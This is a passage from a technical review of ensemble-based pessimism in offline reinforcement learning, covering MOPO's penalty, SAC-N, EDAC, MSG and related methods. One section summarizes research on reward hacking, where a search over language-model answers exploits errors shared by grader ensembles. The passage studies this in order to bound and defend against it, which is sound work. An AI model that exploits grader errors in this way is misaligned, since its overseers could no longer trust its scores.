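For the twelve D4RL datasets, Yu and colleagues chose λ = 1 on eight, 5 on two, 0.5 on one and 2 on one. Later work with different penalties also used values far below 99. *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (2022), which learned from camera images at a discount of 0.99, used λ = 10 for most datasets, 8 for one and 3 for the random ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) trained policies for a four-legged robot and found that λ = 1 worked. At 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in the model by exploiting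 the model's errors, and at 2 or above it became too cautious.

These numbers are not directly comparable, because the u in the proof is a probability difference between 0 and 1, whereas the u in practice is a spread or a variance, in units that depend on the task. They therefore do not show that practitioners use a penalty a hundred times too weak. *UNIQ* (2026) scales its pessimism to each dataset because the size of ensemble disagreement depends on the task. A λ of 1 could be large for one robot and negligible for another. Yu and colleagues say that λ should be larger if u underestimates the true error and smaller if u overestimates it. Since they have no admissible estimator, they leave the choice to the user. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the penalties in use as heuristics, some of which depart from simpler measures closer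 to the theory.

Tuning λ can correct a u that is too small by the same factor everywhere. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reproduced the dynamics model of the four-legged robot, tested the ensemble that its successor added, and found that the members' spread ranked the errors correctly but was too small, even one step ahead. The spread also failed to grow with the length of the rollout as the error did, because the released code feeds the members' average prediction back to all of them at every step. A single λ large enough for the late steps would therefore over-penalize the early ones. Rescaling the spread separately for each number of steps ahead helped with typical errors in the released model, but errors beyond two standard deviations, the kind an optimizer exploits, remained more common than they should be.

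### How a shared error breaks the guarantee

Suppose u is too small in just one place. The robot earns 0.5 per step by walking and 1 per step by running, for discounted returns of 50 and 100. All members predict that a certain lunge takes it from walking into running, but the real robot earns 1 for the lunge, falls, and earns nothing more. Lunging therefore has a return of 100 in the model and 1 in reality.

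The predicted next state (upright) and the real one (fallen) do not overlap, so D = 1 and an admissible u must also be 1. At λ = 99 the penalized return is 100 − 99 = 1, which equals the real return, and the robot keeps walking. If the ensemble members instead agree closely, so that their disagreement gives u = 0.01, the penalty shrinks to 0.99. The penalized return of the lunge is then about 99, and the optimizer picks it over a walk worth 50. Preventing this would require a u above 0.5.

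The result would be the same even if the estimator were admissible at every other state and action, because the optimizer can steer the policy to the exception. This is why the assumption covers *every* state and action. An estimator that is large enough on 99.9% of the recorded data is not guaranteed to be large enough 99.9% of the time for a policy that chooses which states to visit.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* assumes less, requiring the ensemble's error bound to hold only near the data, since such bounds can be "loose or invalid" elsewhere. Its algorithm ends the rollout wherever a separate learned score, the energy, rates even the most plausible next state as too implausible. The resulting guarantee has one term for the ensemble's uncertainty near the data and another equal to 2·r_max/(1 − γ) times the probability that the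 best policy ever enters a region where rollouts end. With the numbers above, a 10% probability accounts for up to 20 points of lost return. That seems a more realistic account of what ensembles can do, but the guarantee now depends on the energy function, which is also a network trained on the recorded data. If it rates an unfamiliar lunge as plausible, the rollout continues and the proof again depends on the members disagreeing enough.

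*Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which disagreement off the data stays above zero for the rest of training. Training can move the members' parameters only so far before it converges. If two members' predictions for some input differ by 1 and the remaining training can shift each of them by at most 0.3, they will still differ by at least 0.4. Near the data, training closes the gap between predictions, so the condition fails there, as it should. Where the condition holds, disagreement can't vanish, but it can still be too small for MOPO's proof, which needs u to be at least as large as the error. A disagreement of 0.4 is not enough if the error is 8.

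Ni and colleagues describe the conservative approach as maximizing return under the worst of the environment models that fit the data. If those models include the real environment, the worst-case return cannot exceed the real return. An ensemble replaces the whole set of models with a few samples. The lowest of five predicted returns is still safe if at least one member predicts no more than the chosen policy's real return. For action B, the lowest estimate was 8.9 and the true value was 1. Many models that fit the data would have predicted 1 for B, but none of the five networks did, and all five were trained the same way.

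### Splitting the error into two parts

The algebra of shared errors is the same for any set of predictors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work it out for models that grade a language model's answers. Each of J members scores every candidate answer to a prompt, and the score of member j for candidate a is

score = q(a) + b_j + e_j(a).

Here q(a) is the true quality, b_j is an offset that is the same for all candidates, and e_j(a) is an error that varies between candidates and averages zero over them. The offsets make all scores for a prompt too high or too low, but only the errors e_j(a) can change which candidate has the highest average score.

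For one candidate, each member's error is the members' mean error plus that member's deviation from the mean. The mean error shifts the ensemble's average score by the same amount. The deviations sum to zero, so they don't affect the average, and disagreement depends only on them (apart from differences between the offsets). If we treat the J errors as a vector in J dimensions, the mean error determines its component along (1, 1, …, 1), and disagreement measures the perpendicular component.

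The members' mean error can be large while their variance is small, or the reverse. For action B, the five errors were 8, 8.1, 7.9, 8 and 8, which have a mean of 8 and a variance of 0.004. Five members with errors of −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10 have a variance of 50, but their average prediction is correct.

How large the mean error tends to be depends on how similar the members' errors are. If each has variance σ² and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ, then

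variance of the mean error = σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J),

expected disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ) · (J − 1)/J.

Adding the two lines gives σ² for any J and ρ. So if the size of the members' individual errors is fixed, any reduction in disagreement increases the variance of the mean error by the same amount. A narrow spread is reassuring only if it comes from small individual errors rather than similar ones. Telling these cases apart requires knowing σ², which requires the true values.

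By the first formula, the mean of J members with correlation ρ has the same variance as the mean of J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent members. Five members with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and adding more members at that correlation can never raise the figure above 2.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no clever statistic gets around this. Take any function h(a) that averages zero over the candidates. Add it to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error:

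(q + h) + b_j + (e_j − h) = q + b_j + e_j.

The scores are unchanged, and so is anything computed from them, including their average, minimum, spread and correlations, but the mean error has changed by −h. The members' outputs are identical whether they overrate the lunge by 8 or it is as good as they predict.

The one-line proof covers every rule in the previous section and any other rule that uses only the members' predictions. It holds for any J, so training more members of the same kind does not help. An assumption about the structure of the errors, for instance that shared errors are small, could break the tie. So could a source of information outside the ensemble, which Afrin and Shihab call an *anchor*.

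In offline reinforcement learning, the recorded outcomes show every ensemble member's errors on the recorded steps, including errors that all members share. They give no direct evidence about unrecorded steps, which may well include the actions the optimizer selects. A researcher with a simulator can look up the true outcome of any action and measure the shared error exactly, which is why much of the evidence in this field comes from simulators.

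For language-model answers there is often no exact anchor, so researchers compare the ensemble with a stronger evaluator. Afrin and Shihab show that the evaluator's own independent errors cannot be distinguished from shared error in the ensemble. If the anchor's error has variance 1, the estimated variance of the mean error rises by 1 and disagreement stays the same. Using two anchors with independent errors removes the distortion. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, the estimate from one anchor rose to 1.626 as its noise increased, while the estimate from two stayed at about 0.62. But the scores of two real evaluators from different families had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them was a poor anchor for open-ended answers.

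### How the overestimate grows with the search

A shared error does harm when a search selects for it. Afrin and Shihab consider a search that draws K candidates and keeps the one with the highest average score. They assume that the mean errors are *sub-Gaussian*, which means that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with some variance v. The winner's expected overestimate is then at most

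average offset + √(2 · v · ln K).

To prove this, let z_1, …, z_K be the mean errors of the candidates. For any positive number t, exp(t · max z) is one of the terms exp(t · z_k), so it is no larger than their sum. Each term averages at most exp(t²v/2) by assumption, so the sum averages at most K · exp(t²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the average of max z is at most (ln K)/t + t·v/2. Setting t = √(2 ln K/v) minimizes this bound and gives the result. The proof does not require the candidates' errors to be independent.

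A similar bound limits the *regret*, the difference in true quality between the best candidate and the one selected. The selected candidate scored at least as high as the best one, so its mean error must exceed the best one's by at least the quality lost. The expected regret is therefore at most the expected gap between the largest and smallest errors, which is at most 2√(2 · v · ln K).

The next table applies this to the earlier example of 1,000 equally worthless candidates, with each ensemble member's errors normally distributed with variance 1. The expected overestimate is the standard deviation of the mean error times 3.24, which is the average maximum of 1,000 independent standard normal errors.

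| Ensemble | Variance of mean error | Expected disagreement | Winner's overestimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 1 | – | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| Five, independent | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.45 | 1.66 |
| Five, correlation 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Infinitely many, correlation 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Correlation matters more here than the size of the search. Increasing K from a thousand to a million doubles ln K and raises the bound by 41%, while increasing the correlation from 0 to 0.5 in an ensemble of five triples v and raises the bound by 73%. The bound is the same for a search over a thousand candidates using five members with correlation 0.5 as for a search over a billion using five independent members.

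A disagreement penalty cannot help in this example, because every candidate is equally uncertain. Where disagreement does grow in proportion to the errors, the right λ still depends on the correlation. With five members, the λ at which the typical penalty equals one standard deviation of the mean error is

| Correlation ρ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ needed | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 11 |

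To cover the worst error among a thousand candidates rather than a typical one, these values have to be about 3.7 times larger, which makes them 4.6 at a correlation of 0.5 and 12.6 at 0.9. The recorded data can provide an estimate of ρ for familiar steps, but ρ may be higher for unfamiliar ones, where nobody can measure it offline.

### Stress tests and audits

Afrin and Shihab tested their bounds on simulated scores in 120 combinations of ensemble size (one to eight members), number of candidates (two to 32) and correlation (0 to 0.9). No average exceeded its bound. The winner's overestimate reached at most 56% of its bound and the regret at most 12%, so the regret bound is very loose. They drew the errors from the distribution the theorem assumes, so the test checks the algebra and the code but gives little evidence about real models.

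Their tests on real evaluators are small. In one, an ensemble of four evaluators from three model families was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent members, although noise in the anchor probably makes that figure too low. Using all four evaluators instead of one cut the overestimate for the highest-scoring of 32 answers from 1.19 to 0.80 with one answer-writing model and from 1.27 to 0.69 with another. Regret fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. An ensemble can apparently make the chosen answer's score more realistic without choosing a much better answer.

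Another test compared six ways of combining five evaluators on school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. The plain average picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems. The average minus a disagreement penalty did so for 10.8%, a difference well within chance, and taking the lowest score also gave 10.8%. The language model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, so there was little room for any method to stand out. Penalties brought no visible gain when the evaluators all scored the same 32 candidates, but it is hard to conclude from this that they are useless.

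Afrin and Shihab also derive a certificate that uses two anchors to put an upper limit on the shared error, without assuming that errors are normally distributed. On the mathematics problems, the certificate was valid but uninformative in all 855 settings. They estimated the variance from 80 pairs of answers and calculate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

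The split into mean error and deviations carries over completely because it is arithmetic on several predictions of the same quantity, such as a joint angle in the next state, the return of a plan or the value of an action. The identification limit also carries over, since five dynamics models that all predict a successful lunge produce the same outputs whether or not the real robot falls.

The search bound only partly carries over. It comes closest to fitting a planner that samples a fixed number of random action sequences and keeps the best one. But planners like PETS sample each round of candidates near the best of the previous round, so their search can exceed the bound.

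Suppose a planner draws 500 candidates whose errors are independent and standard normal. The winner's error averages 3.0. The planner then draws 500 more near the winner. Because the model extrapolates smoothly, each new candidate's error has a correlation of 0.9 with the winner's and is otherwise independent. The new errors average 2.7 instead of 0, and the largest averages about 4.1, which is more than both the 3.2 expected from a single round of 1,000 independent candidates and the bound of 3.7 for 1,000 candidates.

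Afrin and Shihab extend their theorem to adaptive searches, provided each new candidate's error still averages zero given the search history. In the example, this condition fails after one round. They acknowledge that repeated policy training can violate the condition, since the policy may move to regions where the scores are no longer calibrated. Policy training is an extreme case because it takes many thousands of small steps towards higher predicted return, and there is no fixed K to put into the formula.

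The assumption about tails is also doubtful. Errors can compound over a rollout, so a few plans may have enormous errors while most have small ones. If the errors had the heavier tail of an exponential distribution, with the same standard deviation of 1, the best of a thousand worthless candidates would look 6.5 points too good instead of 3.2, and the best of a million would look 13.4 points too good instead of 4.9. The overestimate would grow with ln K instead of √(ln K), so a larger search would be much more dangerous than the Gaussian example suggests.

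Q-functions add a further complication because, with bootstrapping, the search changes the errors themselves. *CARE-VI* (2026), a method for choosing actions with two Q-functions, still starts from the same algebra. The difference between the two estimates contains only the errors they do not share, because common errors cancel. Instead of relying on the raw difference, the method calibrates a separate error limit for each candidate action, allows for a bias of limited size, and then makes the limits hold for all candidates at once without assuming that their errors are independent. In controlled tests with normally distributed errors, including shared ones, the limits held even where the two estimates almost coincided. The calibration in these tests covered the shared error, which agreement between the Q-functions cannot measure.

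## Proofs and toy problems: ensembles of Q-functions

Many offline algorithms learn only a Q-function and a policy from the recorded steps, without a dynamics model. They have no simulated steps to penalize or cut short, so any pessimism has to go into the value estimates. An ensemble of Q-functions can supply it. Work from 2021 and 2022 found two weaknesses in these ensembles. The members can agree about actions close to the recorded ones, and a common way of training them can turn the penalty into a bonus.

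### SAC-N: the lowest of N estimates

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard algorithm for robots that can still practise. Its policy draws each action at random from a learned distribution and earns a small bonus for staying random. SAC trains two Q-functions and uses the lower of their estimates, which offsets some of the overestimation that comes from maximizing. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, applied SAC to fixed datasets and raised the number of Q-functions from two to N. In this version, SAC-N, a training step goes as follows:

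1. Draw a batch of recorded steps (s, a, r, s′) and let the policy choose an action a′ in each next state s′.
2. Compute the target y = r + γ · (lowest Qⱼ(s′, a′) + randomness bonus), using slowly updated copies of the N Q-functions.
3. Move all N estimates Qⱼ(s, a) towards y.
4. Adjust the policy so that its actions in the recorded states have a higher lowest estimate, again with the randomness bonus.

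Using the ensemble's minimum in the training target limits how far an inflated estimate can spread through bootstrapping, and using it in the policy's objective steers the policy away from actions to which even one member assigns a low value.

On the hopper-medium dataset, which comes from a policy about a third as good as the expert, SAC with two Q-functions scored 0.8 and SAC-N scored 100.3. Over 18 datasets for the three walkers, SAC with two Q-functions averaged 16.2 and SAC-N averaged 84.5. CQL (conservative Q-learning), the best earlier method, averaged 73.7 on them. CQL lowers the value estimates for actions that the policy favours and raises those for recorded actions, without measuring uncertainty.

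### How much the minimum subtracts

An and colleagues explain the result by treating the N estimates as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. A known approximation then gives

expected lowest estimate ≈ m − c · σ, where c = Φ⁻¹((N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1)),

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Taking the minimum is therefore roughly the same as subtracting a disagreement penalty with λ = c.

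| Number of Q-functions N | 2 | 10 | 50 | 500 | 19,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple c of the standard deviation | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

SAC-N can strengthen the penalty only by training more networks, and going from 10 to 500 less than doubles c. Where the standard deviation is zero, the minimum equals the mean, so there is no penalty at any N. In the earlier example, all five members valued action B at about 9 although it was worth 1, and the standard deviation was 0.06. An ensemble of 500 with that spread would subtract about 0.2.

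The penalty did fall more heavily on unfamiliar actions in at least one test. On halfcheetah-medium, An and colleagues measured the gap between the mean and the minimum estimate for recorded actions and for actions sampled uniformly at random. The gap was larger for the random actions throughout training, and the difference widened as N grew. But instead of sampling at random, a policy is trained to choose actions whose lowest estimate is high, and these are the most likely to combine a large error with a small spread.

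SAC-N needed 10 networks on HalfCheetah, mostly 20 on Walker2d, and 200 to 500 on Hopper, with 500 for hopper-medium. An and colleagues found these numbers by testing the finished policies in the simulator. On hopper-medium, SAC-N scored only 7.3 with 50 networks. Going from 50 to 500 raises c from 2.3 to 3.0, which seems a small change to take a policy from falling over to expert level.

### Aligned gradients leave a direction without a penalty

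An and colleagues looked for the cause in the gradients of the Q-functions with respect to the action. The gradient gⱼ of member j at a recorded action a points in the direction that raises that member's estimate fastest. Policy training follows these gradients, so they determine the direction in which the policy moves away from the data.

Suppose all members agree on the value of the recorded action, as training encourages them to, and that each Q-function is nearly linear close to it. Let w be a direction of length 1 in the space of actions. Member j's estimate for the action a distance k away in that direction is

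Qⱼ(s, a + k·w) ≈ Q(s, a) + k · ⟨w, gⱼ⟩,

where ⟨w, gⱼ⟩ is the inner product. The first term is the same for every member, so all the disagreement comes from the second:

variance of Qⱼ(s, a + k·w) ≈ k² · wᵀVw,

where V is the covariance matrix of the N gradients. If the gradients are identical, V is zero and the members agree about every nearby action, whether or not they are right.

To get a bound, An and colleagues assume that every gradient has length 1. The variances along the perpendicular axes of the action space then add up to 1 − ‖ḡ‖², where ḡ is the average gradient. Let 1 − ε be the inner product of the two least similar gradients. Every other pair is at least that similar, so

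‖ḡ‖² = (1/N²) · (N + sum of ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ over all i ≠ j) ≥ 1 − ε(N − 1)/N.

The variances therefore add up to at most ε(N − 1)/N. The smallest of them, along the direction w_min, cannot exceed their average, and with d components in an action this gives the proposition:

variance of Qⱼ(s, a + k·w_min) ≤ (1/d) · ((N − 1)/N) · k² · ε.

Hopper has three motors, so d = 3. With N = 50, ε = 0.01 and a move of length k = 0.5, the standard deviation along w_min is at most 0.029. Taking the minimum over the 50 members then lowers the estimate by at most about 0.064. The members can predict a gain of up to 0.5 from the same move.

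The penalty tends to be missing in directions where all members predict a steep rise, as an example with two motors and two members shows. Suppose the two gradients have equal length and lie 10 degrees to either side of straight ahead. For a move of k straight ahead, both members predict a gain of 0.98k, so their disagreement is zero. For a sideways move of k, one predicts a gain of 0.17k and the other a loss of 0.17k. The penalty therefore discourages sideways moves but not moves straight ahead. If the true value falls straight ahead, the two members share the error. Equal gradient lengths make this example extreme, since members whose gradients differ in length would at least disagree about how steep the rise is.

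An and colleagues also measured alignment on hopper-medium and found that scores were poor when the gradients were well aligned. This is fairly weak evidence about the cause. Their measure is the inner product of the least similar pair of gradients, and an ensemble of 500 has 124,750 pairs against 1,225 for an ensemble of 50, so the larger ensemble will almost always contain a less similar pair. Changing the alignment while keeping N fixed gives better evidence.

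### EDAC: training the gradients apart

EDAC (Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic) is SAC-N with one more term in the loss. Ideally, the term would increase the smallest variance directly, but computing that inside every training step is expensive. An and colleagues increase the sum of the variances instead, which amounts to shrinking the average gradient. The added term is

η/(N − 1) · sum of ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ over all pairs i ≠ j,

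averaged over recorded states and actions. It penalizes members for having similar gradients, and η sets its weight. At η = 0, EDAC is the same as SAC-N. With 50 Q-functions on the Hopper datasets, the scores were:

| Hopper dataset | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.3 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Medium-replay | 100.9 | 101.0 | 20.6 |
| Medium | 7.3 | 101.6 | 75.5 |
| Medium-expert | 46.9 | 110.7 | 109.8 |
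| Expert | 2.3 | 110.1 | 109.9 |

The jump from 7.3 to 101.6 on hopper-medium is strong evidence that alignment, or something else the added term corrects, was limiting SAC-N's performance. The term made no difference on medium-replay data, which contains many kinds of behaviour and which SAC-N already handled. It hurt performance on random data, which fits the finding of Ni and colleagues that heavy pessimism hurts most when the dataset contains little good behaviour.

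EDAC averaged 85.2 over the 18 walker datasets and SAC-N averaged 84.5, so the gain was mostly in memory and training time. EDAC used 10 networks for HalfCheetah and Walker2d and 50 for Hopper. On hopper-medium, it used 1.8 GB of memory and took 31 seconds per 1,000 training steps, compared with 5.1 GB and 44 seconds for SAC-N.

A more obvious way to get disagreement is to reward the members for giving different values to the recorded actions. An and colleagues tried this on walker2d-expert with three different weights. The returns were 511, 20 and 368, against 5,236 for EDAC. With the smallest weight the estimates grew until they overflowed, and with the other two they fell far too low. A penalty is useful only if it is larger for unfamiliar actions than for recorded ones. EDAC's standard deviation was 1.2 on recorded actions and 10.5 on random ones, compared with 10.6 and 15.1 for the best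 of the alternatives.

EDAC creates disagreement near the data whether or not the estimates there are wrong. If the added term succeeded completely, the gradients would point evenly in all directions, and the standard deviation at distance k from the recorded action would be k/√d in every direction. The penalty would then depend only on that distance. The rest of the loss works against this extreme, and An and colleagues found that EDAC's policies chose a wider range of actions than CQL's did. Still, part of EDAC's protection comes from an assumption built into the loss that actions far from the recorded ones should be distrusted. This assumption can guard against errors that all the members share, which their own estimates cannot reveal, but it also penalizes good actions that are unfamiliar.

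The proposition does not fully explain when these ensembles fail. The deviations of N gradients from their average span at most N − 1 dimensions, so if an ensemble has no more members than the action has components, there is always a direction along which all the members' predictions change at the same rate, to first order. EDAC used only 20 networks for a task in which a simulated robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom turns a pen. If each degree of freedom has its own motor, there were at least five such directions. EDAC still scored 52.1 when trained on 5,000 steps of human demonstrations, while SAC-N with 100 networks scored 9.5. An unpenalized direction seems to do harm only if the members also predict a gain along it.

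### How a shared target can turn the penalty into a bonus

In SAC-N and EDAC, all members train towards the same target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) argue in *Why So Pessimistic?* that this common practice is flawed. They compare two ways of estimating the value of a fixed policy. With *shared targets*, all members train towards the same pessimistic target for each recorded step, which is the reward plus γ times the ensemble's mean estimate for the next action minus one standard deviation. With *independent targets*, member i uses only its own estimate and trains towards r + γ · Qᵢ(s′, a′), and the algorithm subtracts the standard deviation after training.

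Linear extrapolation illustrates the danger of shared targets. If a line is fitted through two points, at x = 0 and x = 1, its prediction at x = 2 is twice the second value minus the first, so lowering the first value by 1 raises the prediction by 1. Neural networks extrapolate in more complicated ways, but lowering a target in one place can also raise their estimate in another. A penalty that lowers the target for one action can therefore act as a bonus for another.

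The theorem makes this precise for infinitely wide networks that differ only in their initial weights. Let C be a matrix with a row and a column for every recorded step. Its entry in row p and column q is the amount by which the estimate for the next action of step p rises when the target of step q rises by 1. Repeated bootstrapping passes these effects on, and their total is B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …, which converges if γ‖C‖ < 1. Finally, let eᵢ be the deviation of member i after a single round of fitting, with one entry for each recorded step. Both methods then start from the same average estimate and, after many rounds, subtract

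independent targets: standard deviation over i of (B · eᵢ),

shared targets: B · (standard deviation over i of eᵢ).

With independent targets, the deviations pass through the bootstrapping before the standard deviation is taken, so the penalty cannot be negative. With shared targets, the standard deviation is taken first, and multiplying by B can then make the result negative because C can contain negative entries.

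Suppose two recorded steps have next actions a₁ and a₂, and γ = 0.9. After one round of fitting, the members' standard deviation is 0.2 at a₁ and 1 at a₂. Raising the target of step 2 by 1 lowers the estimate at a₁ by 0.5, and there are no other effects. With shared targets, subtracting the standard deviation of 1 at a₂ lowers the target of step 2 by 0.9, which raises the estimate at a₁ by 0.45. Subtracting the standard deviation of 0.2 at a₁ leaves a bonus of 0.25. With independent targets, a member that deviated from the ensemble mean by e₁ at a₁ and e₂ at a₂ after the first round now deviates by e₁ − 0.45·e₂ at a₁. If e₁ and e₂ are uncorrelated, the standard deviation at a₁ is 0.49, and the action gets a penalty.

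Shared targets can also penalize far too much. If C has no negative entries, the shared penalty is at least as large as the independent one. Suppose every step along a path adds a deviation with standard deviation σ, and each estimate simply follows the target of the next step. At γ = 0.99, the shared penalties add up to σ/(1 − γ) = 100σ. With independent targets, deviations uncorrelated between steps partly cancel, and the penalty is σ/√(1 − γ²), or about 7σ.

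To show that a bonus can arise in ordinary data, Ghasemipour and colleagues ran a simulation with linear Q-functions. States and actions each had 30 random components, and each dataset held five episodes of five steps. They generated 1,000 datasets and discarded those for which the estimates might diverge. They found a bonus for at least one next action in 221 of the rest, or at least 22% of the datasets they kept. The count does not measure how large the bonuses were, and odd extrapolation is unusually easy with only 25 random steps and 60 inputs per step.

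Shared targets did better in a second toy problem. The state is a position between −1 and 1, the policy always moves 0.1 to the right, and only positions beyond 0.75 earn a reward. Ghasemipour and colleagues removed all data between −0.33 and 0.33. With independent targets, the ensemble members disagreed about positions to the left of the gap, from which the policy has to cross it, and mostly agreed about positions to the right. This is the desired behavior, but shared targets gave similar lower bounds, so the failure does not occur in every problem.

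The same toy problem also shows how much the theorem's networks differ from real ones. As the researchers widened the networks using the type of scaling the theorem assumes, the members' disagreement became very small. Networks of ordinary width gave more sensible results. Ghasemipour and colleagues suspect that infinitely wide networks of this type cannot learn features from the data, and a different scaling preserved the disagreement at large widths.

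### MSG: independent targets on mazes

MSG (Model Standard-deviation Gradients) addresses this by training each Q-function independently, with targets computed from its own slowly updated copy. The policy then maximizes the mean estimate minus λ times the standard deviation, with λ = 4 or 8 in most experiments. The strength of the penalty therefore doesn't depend on the size of the ensemble. Four networks are enough to apply λ = 4, whereas SAC-N would need about 19,000 to subtract that much by taking a minimum.

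MSG also has an optional term, weighted by α, that favours recorded actions, as CQL's does. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that this term can be necessary when the dataset shows only one kind of behaviour, such as an expert's. They believe that an ensemble trained without examples of bad actions cannot predict how bad those actions would be. The term can also help with robots like Hopper and Walker2d, where a small deviation may lead to a fall.

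On the walkers, MSG was about as good as earlier methods, and using 64 networks instead of four made no noticeable difference. The clearest results came from D4RL's *antmaze* tasks, in which a four-legged robot has to get from one corner of a maze to the opposite one and earns a reward only when it arrives. In the data, the robot runs along arbitrary paths, so the algorithm has to piece together a route from parts of different episodes. The table compares MSG with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids estimating values for unrecorded actions.

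| Maze and dataset | IQL | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

The ensemble is not responsible for all of these results. Seven of the eight MSG scores in the table come from runs that used the CQL-like term; the exception is the 72.6 on the large maze with "play" data. Ghasemipour and colleagues also chose λ and α for each task by testing policies in the simulator. Still, the scores on the large mazes rose with the number of networks, which suggests that the ensemble contributed.

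Versions of MSG with shared targets differed from MSG in only two lines of code, but they failed completely on these mazes with either four or 64 networks. On the walkers, with four networks, a shared target based on the minimum, as in SAC-N, did as well as MSG, while one based on the mean minus the standard deviation did much worse. With 64 networks, the minimum also did much worse on seven of 12 datasets.

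These comparisons show that independent targets work better on the mazes, but they don't establish that the theorem's bonus is why. An excessive penalty would produce the same failure, because the only reward is many steps away and a penalty at each step could easily cancel it. Excessive pessimism would also fit the decline on the walkers at 64 networks, since An and colleagues got their best HalfCheetah scores with a shared minimum over only ten. Deciding between the two explanations would require measuring the sign of the penalty during training on the mazes.

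### Larger batches and longer training

Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL*, found that SAC-N needs fewer networks if each training step uses more data. Their version, LB-SAC, increases the batch size from 256 to 10,000 recorded steps and multiplies the learning rate by 6.25, the square root of the increase in batch size. On nine walker datasets its average score was 93.4, the same as EDAC's and slightly higher than SAC-N's (92.6). It never used more than 50 networks, and training took about a quarter to a third of the time.

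Nikulin and colleagues tested an explanation based on how disagreement develops during training. The standard deviation levels off for recorded actions but keeps growing for random ones, and larger batches speed this up. When they trained SAC-N with ordinary batches for 10 million steps instead of 1 million, it eventually reached the same ratio between the two standard deviations as LB-SAC with an equal number of networks.

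The size of the penalty depends on the length of training as well as on the data, which makes it harder to interpret disagreement as a measure of missing data. An action can look more uncertain after 10 million steps than after 1 million, even though the dataset has not changed. This differs from the theorem of Ghasemipour and colleagues, in which the members share targets and their spread stays the same after every round of fitting. Choosing when to stop training therefore has some of the same effect as choosing λ. Nikulin and colleagues tested many intermediate policies in the simulator to measure how fast training converged, and they acknowledge that this conflicts with the offline setting.

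Hopper-medium was again the exception, since larger batches with 50 networks did not give competitive results. Adding layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside each network, strengthened the penalty and solved the problem with only 25 networks. The same change lowered the score on halfcheetah-medium by almost ten points because it made the policy too cautious.

### Replacing the large ensemble

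MSG with 64 separate networks trained at about a ninth of the speed of a single network, which would be a serious obstacle for larger models. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three less computationally demanding designs in which the members share most of their weights. The batch ensemble did well on the walkers, but all three designs were unreliable on the mazes and failed for most settings.

*Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Luu and colleagues, 2024) uses a design similar to the batch ensemble. In each layer, the members share one weight matrix, and each adds two vectors of its own. The training target uses the lowest of their estimates, as in SAC-N. Nguyen and colleagues report state-of-the-art scores on D4RL with little more computation than one network needs. Their method also trains the policy to make recorded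 actions more likely, so the ensemble is not the only thing that keeps the policy near the data.

Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the pessimism but change what the minimum is taken over. They point out that SAC-N takes the lowest estimate for each action separately and so ignores how the estimates for different actions vary together. Suppose one ensemble member estimates the values of two actions as 10 and 0, and another estimates them as 0 and 10. SAC-N scores both actions at 0, but a policy that picks each action half the time is worth 5 under either member's estimates.

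Their method, ERSAC, replaces the separate minimums with a set of plausible value combinations and scores the policy by the worst combination in the set. If the set is a box that spans the lowest and highest estimate for each action, ERSAC is identical to SAC-N. The smallest set that contains all members' combinations and their mixtures gives the answer 5 in the example. A third choice is an ellipsoid fitted to the estimates, for which the score works out as

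average value of the policy − Υ · (standard deviation of the policy's value across members),

where Υ sets the size of the ellipsoid. This is the typical disagreement penalty again, applied to the policy as a whole instead of to single actions.

The benefit was largest when data was scarce. On LunarLander, a simple spacecraft game, SAC-N scored 69 with 1,000 recorded steps, and the ellipsoid, drawn to cover 90% of the members, scored 97. With 100,000 steps, the scores were 98 and 104. On CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, SAC-N scored 76 and the ellipsoid 79 with 1,000 steps, and the difference vanished with 100,000. In both tasks, as in the Atari games on which Chenreddy and Delage also tested the method, the agent chooses from a short list of actions. Hopper's actions are continuous, so these results are weak evidence about whether an ellipsoid could replace the 500 networks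 there.

ERSAC can also replace the ensemble with a single network that takes a random vector as an extra input, so its estimates vary with the vector as they would between ensemble members. This version matched the ensemble on LunarLander and CartPole with much less computation. Part of the variation comes from a fixed, untrained component of the network. Chenreddy and Delage note that when all estimates are trained towards the same target, the loss is lowest if they collapse to a single value, which makes the penalty zero everywhere. They therefore recommend stopping training early, or adding a term or a fixed component like this one to keep the estimates apart.

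## Experiments with planners that search over action sequences

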